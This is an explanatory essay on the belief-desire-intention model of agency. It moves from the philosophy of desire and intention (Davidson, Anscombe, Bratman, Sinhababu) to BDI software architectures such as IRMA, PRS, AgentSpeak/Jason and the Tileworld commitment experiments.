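# The belief-desire-intention model of agency and the dispositional account of desire

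## What are beliefs, desires and intentions supposed to explain?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model explains an agent's actions by what the agent takes to be true (its beliefs), what it wants (its desires) and what it has settled on doing (its intentions). The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the model in the 1980s as a theory of human planning, and computer scientists then built it into logics, programming languages and software agents. Using the model requires some notion of desire, and the most widely held view of what desire is is the dispositional account. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

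### Nora makes tea

Nora walks into the kitchen, fills the kettle and takes down a cup. If someone asks her why, she will say that she wants some tea. Few people would need to hear more, but her answer is strictly incomplete, because she must also believe that filling the kettle is a way to get tea. The desire and the belief together make sense of her behaviour, and neither would give her a reason to fill the kettle without the other.

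People constantly explain and predict one another's behavior in this way. Philosophers call this practice, and the loose common knowledge behind it, folk psychology. The example of Nora comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which lists some of folk psychology's platitudes, such as that creatures tend to want what they need to survive and that those who want something tend to notice news relevant to it. Nora's desire shows in more than her trip to the kitchen. She also finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she keeps thinking about it, and having some seems like a good idea to her.

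Beliefs and desires are both propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a state of affairs. If one person believes that it will rain and another wants it to rain, they have different attitudes toward the same state of affairs. When Nora wants tea, her desire is that she drink a cup of tea soon, although "Nora wants tea" sounds as though the object of her desire were a drink. She wouldn't be satisfied if a friend handed her a full cup and took it away before she could taste it, or if she got her tea in ten years. Some philosophers hold that desires can be for objects, which fits the way people talk and may suit animals better. The usual reply is that even an owl hunting a vole wants some particular thing to happen to the vole.

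The state of affairs Nora wants is hard to describe in full. She would object if the tea were stale or contained arsenic, though she probably thought of neither possibility when she went to put the kettle on.

### Reasons as causes

The standard modern version of this kind of explanation comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in Davidson, 2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason for the action.

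A pro-attitude is any state that favours something. Davidson includes urges, wants, moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices, and he counts lifelong traits as well as passing fancies. A person can favour something in this sense without thinking it worthwhile. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

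The belief ties the attitude to a particular act under a description. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, unknown to him, alerts a prowler outside. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two were the same event. So a primary reason explains an action only as the agent conceived of it. An onlooker who saw the light come on and the prowler run would still have to find out which of these Davidson wanted.

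Davidson's more contested thesis was that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that reasons instead explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises an arm once we see the movement as signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he denied that redescription was enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason.

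The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its accompanying belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose that Larry went for the haircut. Davidson holds that this was his reason because the desire for a haircut, with its accompanying belief, caused him to go, and the desire for cream soda did not. Davidson's Challenge is the demand that opponents find another way to distinguish the reason someone acts on from the other reasons they have. Some opponents answer it by considering what the person would have done if the circumstances had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it hadn't been delicious, but would have left it if it hadn't been healthy, then she ate it for her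 health. These opponents hold that such facts depend on her purposes in acting, and they make no appeal to causes.

The philosopher A. I. Melden had objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to signal is logically connected to signalling. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. It is trivially true that the cause of a fire caused the fire, but the fire still had a cause. Another objection was that causes need laws, and there seems to be no law that people who want haircuts go to barbers. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but pointed out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows will break which windows. He thought that any strict laws behind human actions may well be stated in neurological or chemical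 terms.

He also conceded that what we later pick out as *the* reason why someone acted was often only one consideration among many at the time, and that nothing in the belief-desire pair gives its weight against the others. The scheme is therefore much better at making sense of an action afterwards than at predicting it.

It is also not enough for the right belief and desire to cause the right movement, as Davidson himself showed some years later. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. Some proposed repairs require the mental states to keep guiding the movement while it happens. If the rope had been stickier, a man deliberately letting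 go would have moved his hands differently, but the unnerved climber would not have. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully state the right kind of causal connection, and doing so remains a problem for causal theories.

### The shopping list

Belief and desire play different roles in all these examples, and philosophers usually illustrate the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket.

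Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's record in that they should match the world, and desires are like the shopper's list in that the world is to be made to match them. Suppose there is no milk in Nora's fridge. If she believes there is some, she ought to change her mind. If she *wants* there to be some, the lack of milk doesn't make her desire mistaken, and she may go out and buy some.

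J. L. Austin had already used the phrase "direction of fit" in 1953 to discuss how speakers match words to things. Anscombe's passage about the shopping list, which Frost (2012) quotes in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, concerns intentions and orders, not desires. The list expresses the man's intention if he wrote it himself, and works as an order if his wife gave it to him. Later writers extended the contrast to desires. Frost thinks that the two directions are not mirror images of each other, and that this makes the whole idea hopeless.

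Sobel and Copp (2001) make a more specific complaint in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Suppose we explain the contrast by saying that a belief ought to be held only if it is true, while a desire can be proper even when its object is not the case. This explanation assumes that beliefs can be true and that desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference the image was meant to explain. Michael Smith has tried to replace the "ought" with a description of what each state tends to do, which makes direction of fit part of a dispositional account. The shopping list image is a good way to tell beliefs from desires in ordinary cases, but it would be unwise to use it for more than that.

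### Kinds of desire

Nora wants the kettle to boil only as a means to making tea, so her desire is instrumental. A desire is intrinsic if the person wants something at least partly for its own sake. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly. A merely instrumental desire depends on the belief that its object will help bring about something else the person wants. If Nora finds the kettle broken, she stops wanting to switch it on and looks for a saucepan, but she still wants tea as much as before.

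Desires can also be either standing or occurrent. A desire is standing while it plays no part in what is going on in the person's mind, and becomes occurrent when it prompts a thought, a feeling or an action. Someone who wants a new pair of skates for three months, but thinks of them only now and then, has a standing desire for most of that time. People don't always act on their occurrent desires; for example, a person can get up and make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed.

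Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is no more than a tendency to produce them. One objection is that standing desires seem to explain things. Suppose Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter and is delighted. It is natural to say that she noticed the tin because she had wanted all along to try new teas.

The strength of a desire is harder to define, because how readily a desire moves someone to act apparently doesn't always match how much they want the thing. On the usual account, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. But a parent may be readier to do something for a child when wide awake than when half asleep, and it would be odd to conclude that the parent cares less about the child when half asleep.

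### Fragile things

"Tendency" and "readiness" are words for dispositions. To have a disposition is to tend to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. The standard example is a fragile glass. Striking the glass is the stimulus, and its breaking is the manifestation. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out several problems with the obvious definition of a disposition, on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. For example, a glass packed in thick padding would not break if struck, although it seems as fragile as ever. The padding is a mask, meaning that it stops the disposition from showing without removing it.

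A fink, by contrast, changes the disposition just as it is about to be triggered. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire, one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, with a device attached that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if touched. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when a conductor is about to touch it, so that the conditional is true of a wire that lacks the disposition. A thing can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A foam dish does not break easily, but striking it will lead to its breaking if a man who hates the sound of foam is within earshot, ready to tear the dish apart when he hears that sound.

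To repair the simple definition, David Lewis proposed that, roughly, a thing has the disposition if some property inside it would, together with the stimulus, cause the manifestation, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. This handles the wire, which loses the relevant property before it can conduct, but it doesn't obviously handle the padded glass, which keeps its molecular structure and still survives the blow. Other philosophers defend the simple definition and say that the padded glass is not, as things stand, disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without padding. Nobody has produced an analysis that everyone accepts, but the cases are clear enough to use.

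Masks and finks carry over easily to people. Nora might want tea but stay in her chair because she wants even more to finish a phone call, in which case her desire is masked. Or her desire for tea might vanish the moment she smells the kitchen. That would be a fink. Anyone who judged by whether she ever made tea would wrongly conclude that she had not wanted any.

### Which states, and what makes them desires

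Nora's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which states an agent must have to act sensibly, both in a single moment and over a whole day. Davidson's answer in 1963 was beliefs and pro-attitudes. He did not then think that "the intention with which" someone acts refers to a state. He later changed his mind, and Bratman made intentions central, arguing that someone with a desire for clean teeth and a belief about dentists will not get to the dentist until they intend to go. This question is about how an agent is designed, and we can make progress on it without looking closely at what "desire" means.

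The other question is what makes a state a desire, and Davidson and the dispositional account answer it differently. Davidson observed that a substance is soluble if it dissolves when put in water, but that no single test like this settles whether someone has a desire. Desires also show themselves in feelings and in actions they do not justify, and people generally know what they desire without needing a test. He concluded that our failure to define desires as dispositions to act does not come just from a lack of ingenuity. The dispositional account, in its simplest form, does define them this way. It holds that Nora's disposition to get herself some tea *is* her desire for it, and that her pleasant thoughts about tea only happen to accompany it.

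## Why did Bratman treat intention as a separate state?

Davidson's 1963 account suits people who are already acting, but it has trouble with someone who intends to write a book review and hasn't yet opened the book. This person has taken no step, so there is no action for the intention to belong to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases of "pure intending" led Davidson to change his mind, and once he accepted them, he saw no reason to deny that the same state is present when people act.

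Anscombe had treated intentional action as the basic case and approached intending through it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman argued for starting instead with intentions about the future, because we see most clearly there what intentions do. He reworked the paper as a chapter of his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which develops a full theory of intentions as elements of partial plans. Throughout, he argues against the desire-belief model, on which to intend something is just to have certain desires and beliefs.

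### Going to the library

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, rejects Bratman's conclusion but quotes his main example. Suppose Bratman wants to go to Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else then. Even when noon comes, he may still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off and go to a concert. If he *intends* to go to Tanner, he treats the question as settled, and at noon he will normally set off. Desires and intentions are both pro-attitudes, but in Bratman's terms a desire is only a potential influence on conduct, while an intention controls it.

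An intention also has inertia, meaning that someone who has formed one does not normally reconsider it without new information. Further reasoning can start from an intention too. Bratman intends to go to Tanner, and from this he reasons to an intention to take a bus and then, after looking at the timetable, to take a particular bus.

Bratman argues that people decide in advance partly because thinking takes time, and they often have little of it when they have to act. Deciding early lets them think about a later action while they have time. They also need to coordinate what they do on different days, and to coordinate with each other, which is hard if nobody knows what anyone is going to do. Sometimes a person has to settle on one of several options that are equally attractive given everything she wants and believes. Settling on one changes something about her, but it is not obvious which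 desire or belief could have changed.

### A trip to Paris

Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, follow a single intention from beginning to end. Their example, with Nora as the traveller, starts in autumn, when she wants to go to Paris next spring. She wants it enough and thinks it feasible, so she forms the intention to go. Her plan is partial because she has not chosen the dates, transport or a place to stay, and it would be unwise to try to settle them all in autumn. Over the following months she picks a weekend, decides to go by train rather than plane, and books a hotel. Later she chooses the 7 a.m. train over the 9 a.m. one and decides to take the metro to the station. She no longer has the intention after the weekend is over.

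Because she intends to go, she has to work out in time how to get there. Once she has settled on the train, she has no reason to compare flights. If a friend invites her to lunch at home that Saturday, she can refuse without reconsidering the trip to Paris. If the railway cancels the 7 a.m. train, she looks for another one instead of giving up the trip.

Bratman says that prior plans act as a filter of admissibility on options, an idea that he and two colleagues later built into IRMA, a design for software agents. The filter should not exclude every option that conflicts with what Nora believes. Suppose she believes she will be at her desk on Friday afternoon, but only because she has no other plans. Leaving for Paris that afternoon is incompatible with this belief, but she would give up the belief if she decided to leave. Meyer and colleagues therefore count such an option as admissible.

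In their summary, an agent abandons an intention only when she has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has given up some further intention that it served. This seems too strict even for their own example, in which the traveller may cancel the trip to Paris because of an invitation to speak at an important conference. An agent can resist reconsidering an intention and still give it up for reasons other than impossibility.

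### Consistency and coherence

To serve this purpose, plans have to meet certain standards. Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if she could combine them all into one plan without internal conflict. They are strongly consistent if that plan is also consistent with her beliefs, meaning she could carry out all of it if her beliefs were true. He holds that rational intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal, but desires need not be. For example, he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

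The other main demand is means-end coherence. If Nora intends to go to Paris and believes she will get there only if she books a ticket today, she should either intend to book it or give up the trip. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, points out that cases with exactly one possible means are rare. Someone who dislikes one way of reaching her end can usually look for another, so planning is not a series of forced moves.

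Millgram also illustrates why agents with limited time need plans. Timna plans to study for the next couple of hours, so she doesn't have to think about films, the gym or picking up a restaurant shift. But the plan saves her this thinking only if she can rely on it. If she also intended to be at the gym in an hour, she would have to decide again what to do.

### Two video games

Bratman thinks the demand that intentions be consistent refutes what he calls the Simple View, the claim that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

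Bratman imagines playing a video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he is good at such games and hits the target through skill. He seems to hit it intentionally. Next he plays two of these games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, since failing at one game doesn't make his success at the other any less intentional. Finally, suppose the games are linked, and he knows it. If he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. Hitting either one earns a reward, and trying for both gives him a better chance of it, so he again plays both games, and he hits target 1.

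On the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit target 1. His attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would have been irrational. His strategy was sensible, however. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, although he hit target 1 intentionally.

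A defender of the Simple View might say that the only thing the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. That would be true of a man with one gun who could only fire in the general direction of two adjacent targets. In Bratman's case, though, the player guided his hand by the sight of target 1 in particular, and he stopped when he saw that he had hit it. Another defence is that having both intentions is useful, even if they are inconsistent. Bratman replies that the benefit comes from *trying* to hit each target, which the player can do without intending outright to hit either.

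The player may instead have intended to try to hit each target, or to hit each if he could. Bratman says that hitting target 1 was in the "motivational potential" of this intention, meaning that, given the player's desires and beliefs, he could hit it intentionally while carrying out the intention. Bratman admits that the phrase is only a placeholder for an explanation. A rough first explanation is that a person does something intentionally if she wants to do it, intends to try because she wants to, and succeeds in the way she was trying to because of her skill.

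The argument depends on the claim that the demand for consistency applies to intentions about what one is doing now. Bratman defends this claim by pointing out that such intentions are often earlier plans being carried out, and that we don't hold beliefs about the present to a laxer standard than beliefs about the future. But someone who is sure that aiming at a target with all one's skill is intending to hit it could instead give up the consistency demand for such cases.

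### Two bombers

A person may also bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. Suppose Bratman intends to run a marathon and believes that doing so will wear down his sneakers. If he intended to wear them down, he would work out how to do it, but he doesn't. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, we might well say that he wears them down intentionally, but it doesn't follow that he intends to.

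*Double Effect*, from The Information Philosopher, reproduces Bratman's best-known example, in which Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken Enemy by dropping bombs, and both expect the children in a school to die. Terror Bomber plans to bomb the school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next door, and knows that this will destroy the school.

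On Bratman's theory, the two men differ in how the children's deaths figure in their planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they will be in school. He also has to rule out any other operation, such as a troop movement, that would lead Enemy to evacuate them. If they leave at the last minute, he must change his target or fail. Strategic Bomber has none of these concerns, and can bomb the plant just as well if the school is empty. So Terror Bomber intends the deaths, while Strategic Bomber only foresees them. Later logics of intention try to preserve this distinction.

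Ordinary usage gives this some support. *Contrastive Intentions* reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people without philosophical training will often say that someone brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoid saying the person intended it.

Di Nucci objects that the example leaves too much out. If both bombers have the same beliefs about what causes what, the example doesn't explain why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children when he could bomb the plant. If their circumstances differ, that difference might account for any moral difference between them. Di Nucci is criticizing the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to intend. His objection to using the case as a moral test is fair, but it is much weaker against Bratman's point about intention, which requires only that the two men have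 different plans.

### Is an intention a desire after all?

Sinhababu thinks Bratman was too quick to give up on explaining intention in terms of desire. On Sinhababu's account, Nora intends to be in Paris if three conditions hold. She wants to be there. She believes a certain situation will arise in which acting in a certain way would make her being there more likely. And if she came to believe the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start acting that way without further practical reasoning. Their motivational force is the strength of the desire multiplied by the increase in the probability of satisfying it, and it has to exceed the force of any opposing motivation.

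This explains fairly easily how intentions control conduct. In the library example, Bratman has a strong desire but is not yet poised to act on it, whereas Sinhababu's conditions for intention require him to be. Sinhababu can also explain why intentions lead to reasoning about means, since desires in general direct attention to whatever might satisfy them. For example, someone locked out of the house who wants to get in starts thinking about windows.

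Sinhababu says the inertia of intentions needs little explanation, because people don't usually reconsider their beliefs without prompting either. He thinks the exceptions favour his view. Susie intends to leave Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are. She learns nothing new when he does plead, but the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay, and she reconsiders. If intentions consist of desires, they should be only as stable as those desires. Michael Ridge had proposed that intentions also include a desire not to deliberate any more, but Sinhababu objects that people with such a desire would have to keep watching themselves for signs of deliberation.

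His account of why one intention excludes another is less convincing. He says that people who intend to do something usually believe that they will do it, and that this belief keeps them from making conflicting plans. But Bratman gives the example of intending to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing how absent-minded he gets on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. It would still be a mistake for him to arrange to be somewhere else at that time, and he has no belief about his future that could explain why.

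The linked video games raise a related difficulty. The player meets Sinhababu's conditions for each target, so he intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, even though he knows he can't hit both. Yet he is being reasonable. Sinhababu could accept this, since he says he is not giving an account of rational action. But then he has explained how people mostly behave when they have intentions, and the demand that intentions be consistent still needs explaining. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book, King (2018) also asks him to clarify his account of intention by contrasting intention with practical reasoning.

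Sinhababu's claim is about human beings. He grants that people could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires, so an engineer who wants a separate store of intentions doesn't have to refute him first.

### Is it a belief?

Other philosophers reduce intention, or at least its norms, to belief. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something generally think that they will do it. Millgram remarks that this is why it is a joke to say that your retirement is taken care of because you plan to win the lottery. Suppose that Nora intends to go to Paris, and so believes that she will go. If she also believes that she can't get there without booking a ticket, and that she won't book one, her beliefs contradict each other, and perhaps this inconsistency is her only error.

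The bookstore example counts against the claim that intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. A weaker requirement, that one thinks success more likely than not, causes a problem when intentions have to be combined. If Nora gives herself a 60 percent chance of completing each of two independent projects, she gives herself only a 36 percent chance of completing both. She could then rationally intend to complete each project but not both, even though plans are supposed to let us combine intentions.

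Bratman later added that people can be wrong about what they intend. Nora may believe that she intends to book the ticket, and therefore believe that she will book it, without having formed that intention. Her plan is then incoherent even though her beliefs are consistent. The bombers are a problem here too, because Strategic Bomber believes as firmly as Terror Bomber does that he will kill the children.

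### Intentions and reasons

Bratman gave the classic objection to the idea that intentions, as distinct states that guide conduct, give one a reason to do what one intends. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, quotes Bratman's later summary of it, in which a person decides out of weakness of will to pursue one end although her settled judgment favours another. If her intention counted as a further reason, it might tip the balance and so make her bad decision right. This problem is known as bootstrapping. In John Broome's version, a man miscalculates and decides to visit Paris when the reasons are slightly against it, then discovers his mistake before he has spent anything on the trip. Broome says the man should surely change his mind, but if his intention were a reason, it might be enough to justify going.

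Smith is not persuaded, because he thinks weak-willed intentions are defective and so a poor basis for general conclusions about intentions. In Broome's case, discovering the mistake could itself be a stronger reason to reconsider. Smith also finds it plausible that a decision can break a tie between equally strong reasons. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero attributes to Scanlon and Chang the view that intentions provide reasons only when they break ties, and offers a new version of the objection that is meant to work even against them. In *The Bootstrapping Objection*, Piller (2013) argues that Broome's objection fails in every version. Smith is probably right that the familiar cases don't establish a general rule, though, as he says, this doesn't show that intentions are reasons.

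Bratman's planning theory can do without that claim. An intention can settle which options a person considers without adding a reason for any of them. But he came to think that he also had to explain why a person should stick to a plan in a particular case. A general policy of sticking to plans saves time, but suppose that on this occasion Nora has time to spare and would do better to reconsider. Sticking to the plan anyway looks like plan-worship, just as refusing to lie when a lie would clearly do more good looks like rule-worship.

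Bratman argues in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) that the practical benefits of planning are not the whole answer, and that the norms of planning also track what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself. If Nora intends to go to Paris but won't take the steps she believes necessary, there is no clear answer to where she stands on going. So if she has reason to govern her own life, she has a reason on each occasion to keep her intentions consistent and coherent. According to Bratman's earlier paper *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, there is normally such a reason. Smith points out that this lets an existing intention sometimes give someone a reason to take the means, which is a milder kind of bootstrapping, since a person whose intention was foolish can also restore coherence by dropping it.

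Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny deny that there are any special requirements of this sort to explain. Millgram's doubts are more practical. He observes that many people long to be swept away by passion, and that they have children or take jobs that leave them much less able to plan their lives. Bratman at one point restricts his discussion to people who care about governing themselves, but then it is unclear what he can say about everyone else. A battalion commander carrying out someone else's orders is irrational if he adopts a goal and ignores the means to it, and it would be odd if explaining this required a different account from the one for a person who runs her own life. The older argument from limited time covers both of them, since the commander doesn't have time to rethink everything either.

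## How was the model turned into software?

Like Bratman's human planners, a program in a changing environment can face a new situation before it has worked out what to do. Most AI planning programs of the early 1980s were designed as if the world would stay the same until they had finished planning. Decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, did not account for the time needed to calculate it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design in which an agent's existing plans reduce how much thinking it has to do. The design became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

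### Rosie the repair robot

An IRMA agent stores beliefs, desires and intentions, and it organises the intentions into plans. It also has a plan library of recipes for achieving various effects, though it doesn't intend to follow most of these recipes at any given time. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in plans the agent has already adopted, and the opportunity analyser proposes options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's existing plans. The options that pass go on to deliberation, which weighs them against each other and produces new intentions.

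The filter is useful only if it is much quicker than deliberation. For example, it might check only whether a proposed action overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends. Bratman and colleagues would also accept a filter that is "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

An agent that never considered options incompatible with its plans would respond badly to surprises. IRMA therefore has a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent will consider such an option anyway. The agent then weighs the option against the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the intention. The agent is being cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't.

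Rosie is an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Its first job is to fix a faulty display, and it brings a new picture tube, assuming the old one has burned out. When it arrives, it finds that only the contrast setting is wrong. If this triggers the override, Rosie turns up the contrast and saves the tube, so caution helps. In another case, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired. After weighing complicated pros and cons, it chooses repair, which is slightly better than replacement, but it would have done better overall to fit the new tube at once and go on to the next job. Ignoring a slightly better spare tube nearby would be bold, and whether it would be a mistake depends on what else Rosie could have done in the time needed to compare the two tubes.

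No setting of the override is right for every case. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one, although this will sometimes waste time. Bratman and colleagues remark that an agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because its designer could make it take the new option every time.

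### Three things called BDI

The 1988 paper gave a high-level specification but left open how an agent should detect conflicts or monitor its plans as its beliefs change. A working system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), already existed. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had described it in 1986, and Bratman and colleagues cite it as an example of a system that acts on plans whose details are still missing.

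In a later panel discussion, published as Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Pollack distinguished three things that people tend to confuse. A BDI model is any model of practical reasoning that uses the folk-psychological concepts of belief, desire and intention. An IRMA model also embodies what she calls Bratman's Claim, that rational agents focus their reasoning on the intentions they already have and tend to bypass options that conflict with them. PRS is a programming environment in which developers decide how an application's beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another, and can follow Bratman or not.

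So a successful PRS application is not by itself evidence for Bratman's Claim, and someone who rejects the claim can still find BDI models useful. In its broad sense, "BDI model" covers a wide range of architectures. On the same panel, Milind Tambe described Soar, which has roots in cognitive psychology, in BDI terms, counting its selected operators as intentions and its goals as desires.

### The interpreter loop

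Rao and Georgeff argue in *BDI Agents* (1995) that a program in a changing environment needs beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because it can't observe everything at once and has to store what it has observed. It needs desires, meaning information about its objectives, to choose between actions. It needs intentions to store the course of action it has chosen, which it should reconsider only when something significant happens. If it recalculated after every change, it might spend all its time calculating, but if it finished every course of action regardless, it would often be acting on out-of-date information.

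Their interpreter keeps the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a queue of events. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Read the event queue and generate a list of options.
2. Deliberate, selecting some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Carry out an action, if an intention calls for one now.
5. Add any new external events to the queue.
6. Drop the desires and intentions that have been fulfilled.
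7. Drop the desires and intentions that have become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff admit this is an idealisation. It assumes that the agent draws every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no program can do in general, and an agent that tried to prove things before acting might never act. They therefore describe a practical version, a simplified form of PRS and its successor dMARS (the distributed MultiAgent Reasoning System). Its beliefs cover only the current state of the world and are stored as plain facts, without any "if" or "or". Programmers write the plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top of the plan it serves.

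### A blocked corridor

Anand Rao then designed a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), along these lines. Rao (1996) observed that working systems treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, while the logics treated them as modal operators, and he wanted a language with an exact semantics that was close to the working systems. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, describe a free interpreter for an extended version of it. A delivery robot's program in this style might contain four plans:

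```
+request(P) : true
   <- pick_up(P); !at(lab); put_down(P).

+!at(lab) : not blocked(corridor)
   <- go_through(corridor).

+!at(lab) : blocked(corridor)
   <- go_through(courtyard).

-!at(lab) : true
   <- !at(lab).
```

Each plan begins with its trigger. A plus sign means that the agent has gained a belief or a goal, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal. The context comes after the colon and must follow from the agent's beliefs before the agent can use the plan. The steps come after the arrow. In the first plan, when the robot learns of a request for parcel P, it picks up P, gets to the lab and puts P down. The next two plans are alternative ways of getting to the lab. The last makes the robot try again when an attempt to get there has failed.

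Suppose a request arrives and someone has left a pile of boxes in the corridor without the robot knowing. The robot gains a belief about the request, and this change counts as an event. In each cycle, Jason selects one event, finds the plans whose triggers match it, discards those whose contexts don't hold, and chooses one of the rest. Only the first plan matches, so it becomes a new intention. Jason also carries out one step of one intention per cycle, and the robot picks up the parcel.

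The next step, `!at(lab)`, is a subgoal, so it produces another event. Two plans match, but the robot doesn't believe that the corridor is blocked, so it can use only the corridor plan. Jason puts this plan on top of the delivery plan. The robot sets off and meets the boxes, and its action fails. Its sensors add the belief `blocked(corridor)`. Jason removes the failed plan and creates a failure event, which triggers the fourth plan, and the robot again has the goal of getting to the lab. This time it can use only the courtyard plan. Once it reaches the lab, it returns to the delivery plan and puts down the parcel.

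The delivery plan stayed in the stack throughout, so the robot never had to reconsider whether to deliver the parcel. Nora did much the same when she looked for another train instead of giving up Paris. But the robot's persistence depends entirely on the fourth plan. Without it, Jason would have discarded the whole intention and printed a warning, leaving the robot in the corridor still holding the parcel. The fourth plan can also make the robot too persistent. If its sensors never detected the boxes, it would try the corridor again and again. If the courtyard were locked as well, it would keep trying the courtyard, because it has no plan for a third route.

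*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) describes an agent that wants to quench its thirst and so adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has run out of soda but sells bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst altogether, and an agent written in an earlier language, CAN, may wait indefinitely for more soda. Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, is meant as a compromise. Its agent drops the subgoal if it has another usable way to achieve the higher goal. If it has no alternative, it can keep its current plan and wait, since the obstacle may be temporary.

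### Tiles and holes

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. Kinny and Georgeff investigated it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette had presented in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In Georgeff's later summary, a robot moved around the grid collecting points, which appeared, disappeared and changed in value while it planned and moved, and its efficiency was a measure of how well it collected them. A cautious robot replanned at every change, as it should under classical decision theory, while a bold one kept to its plans and replanned only at crucial times.

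Georgeff took the results to show that an agent should commit itself to plans but be able to reconsider them at the right moments. A robot that never replanned was more efficient than the cautious one when the grid changed slowly, but rapidly became worse when the grid changed quickly. Some later researchers call an agent "bold" if it always finishes its current plan before reconsidering, but Georgeff doesn't recommend that kind of boldness in his summary.

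In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. Her agent carried tiles to holes, earning more if their shapes matched, and also had to refuel and build stockpiles. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed always stopped to assess the changes it noticed.

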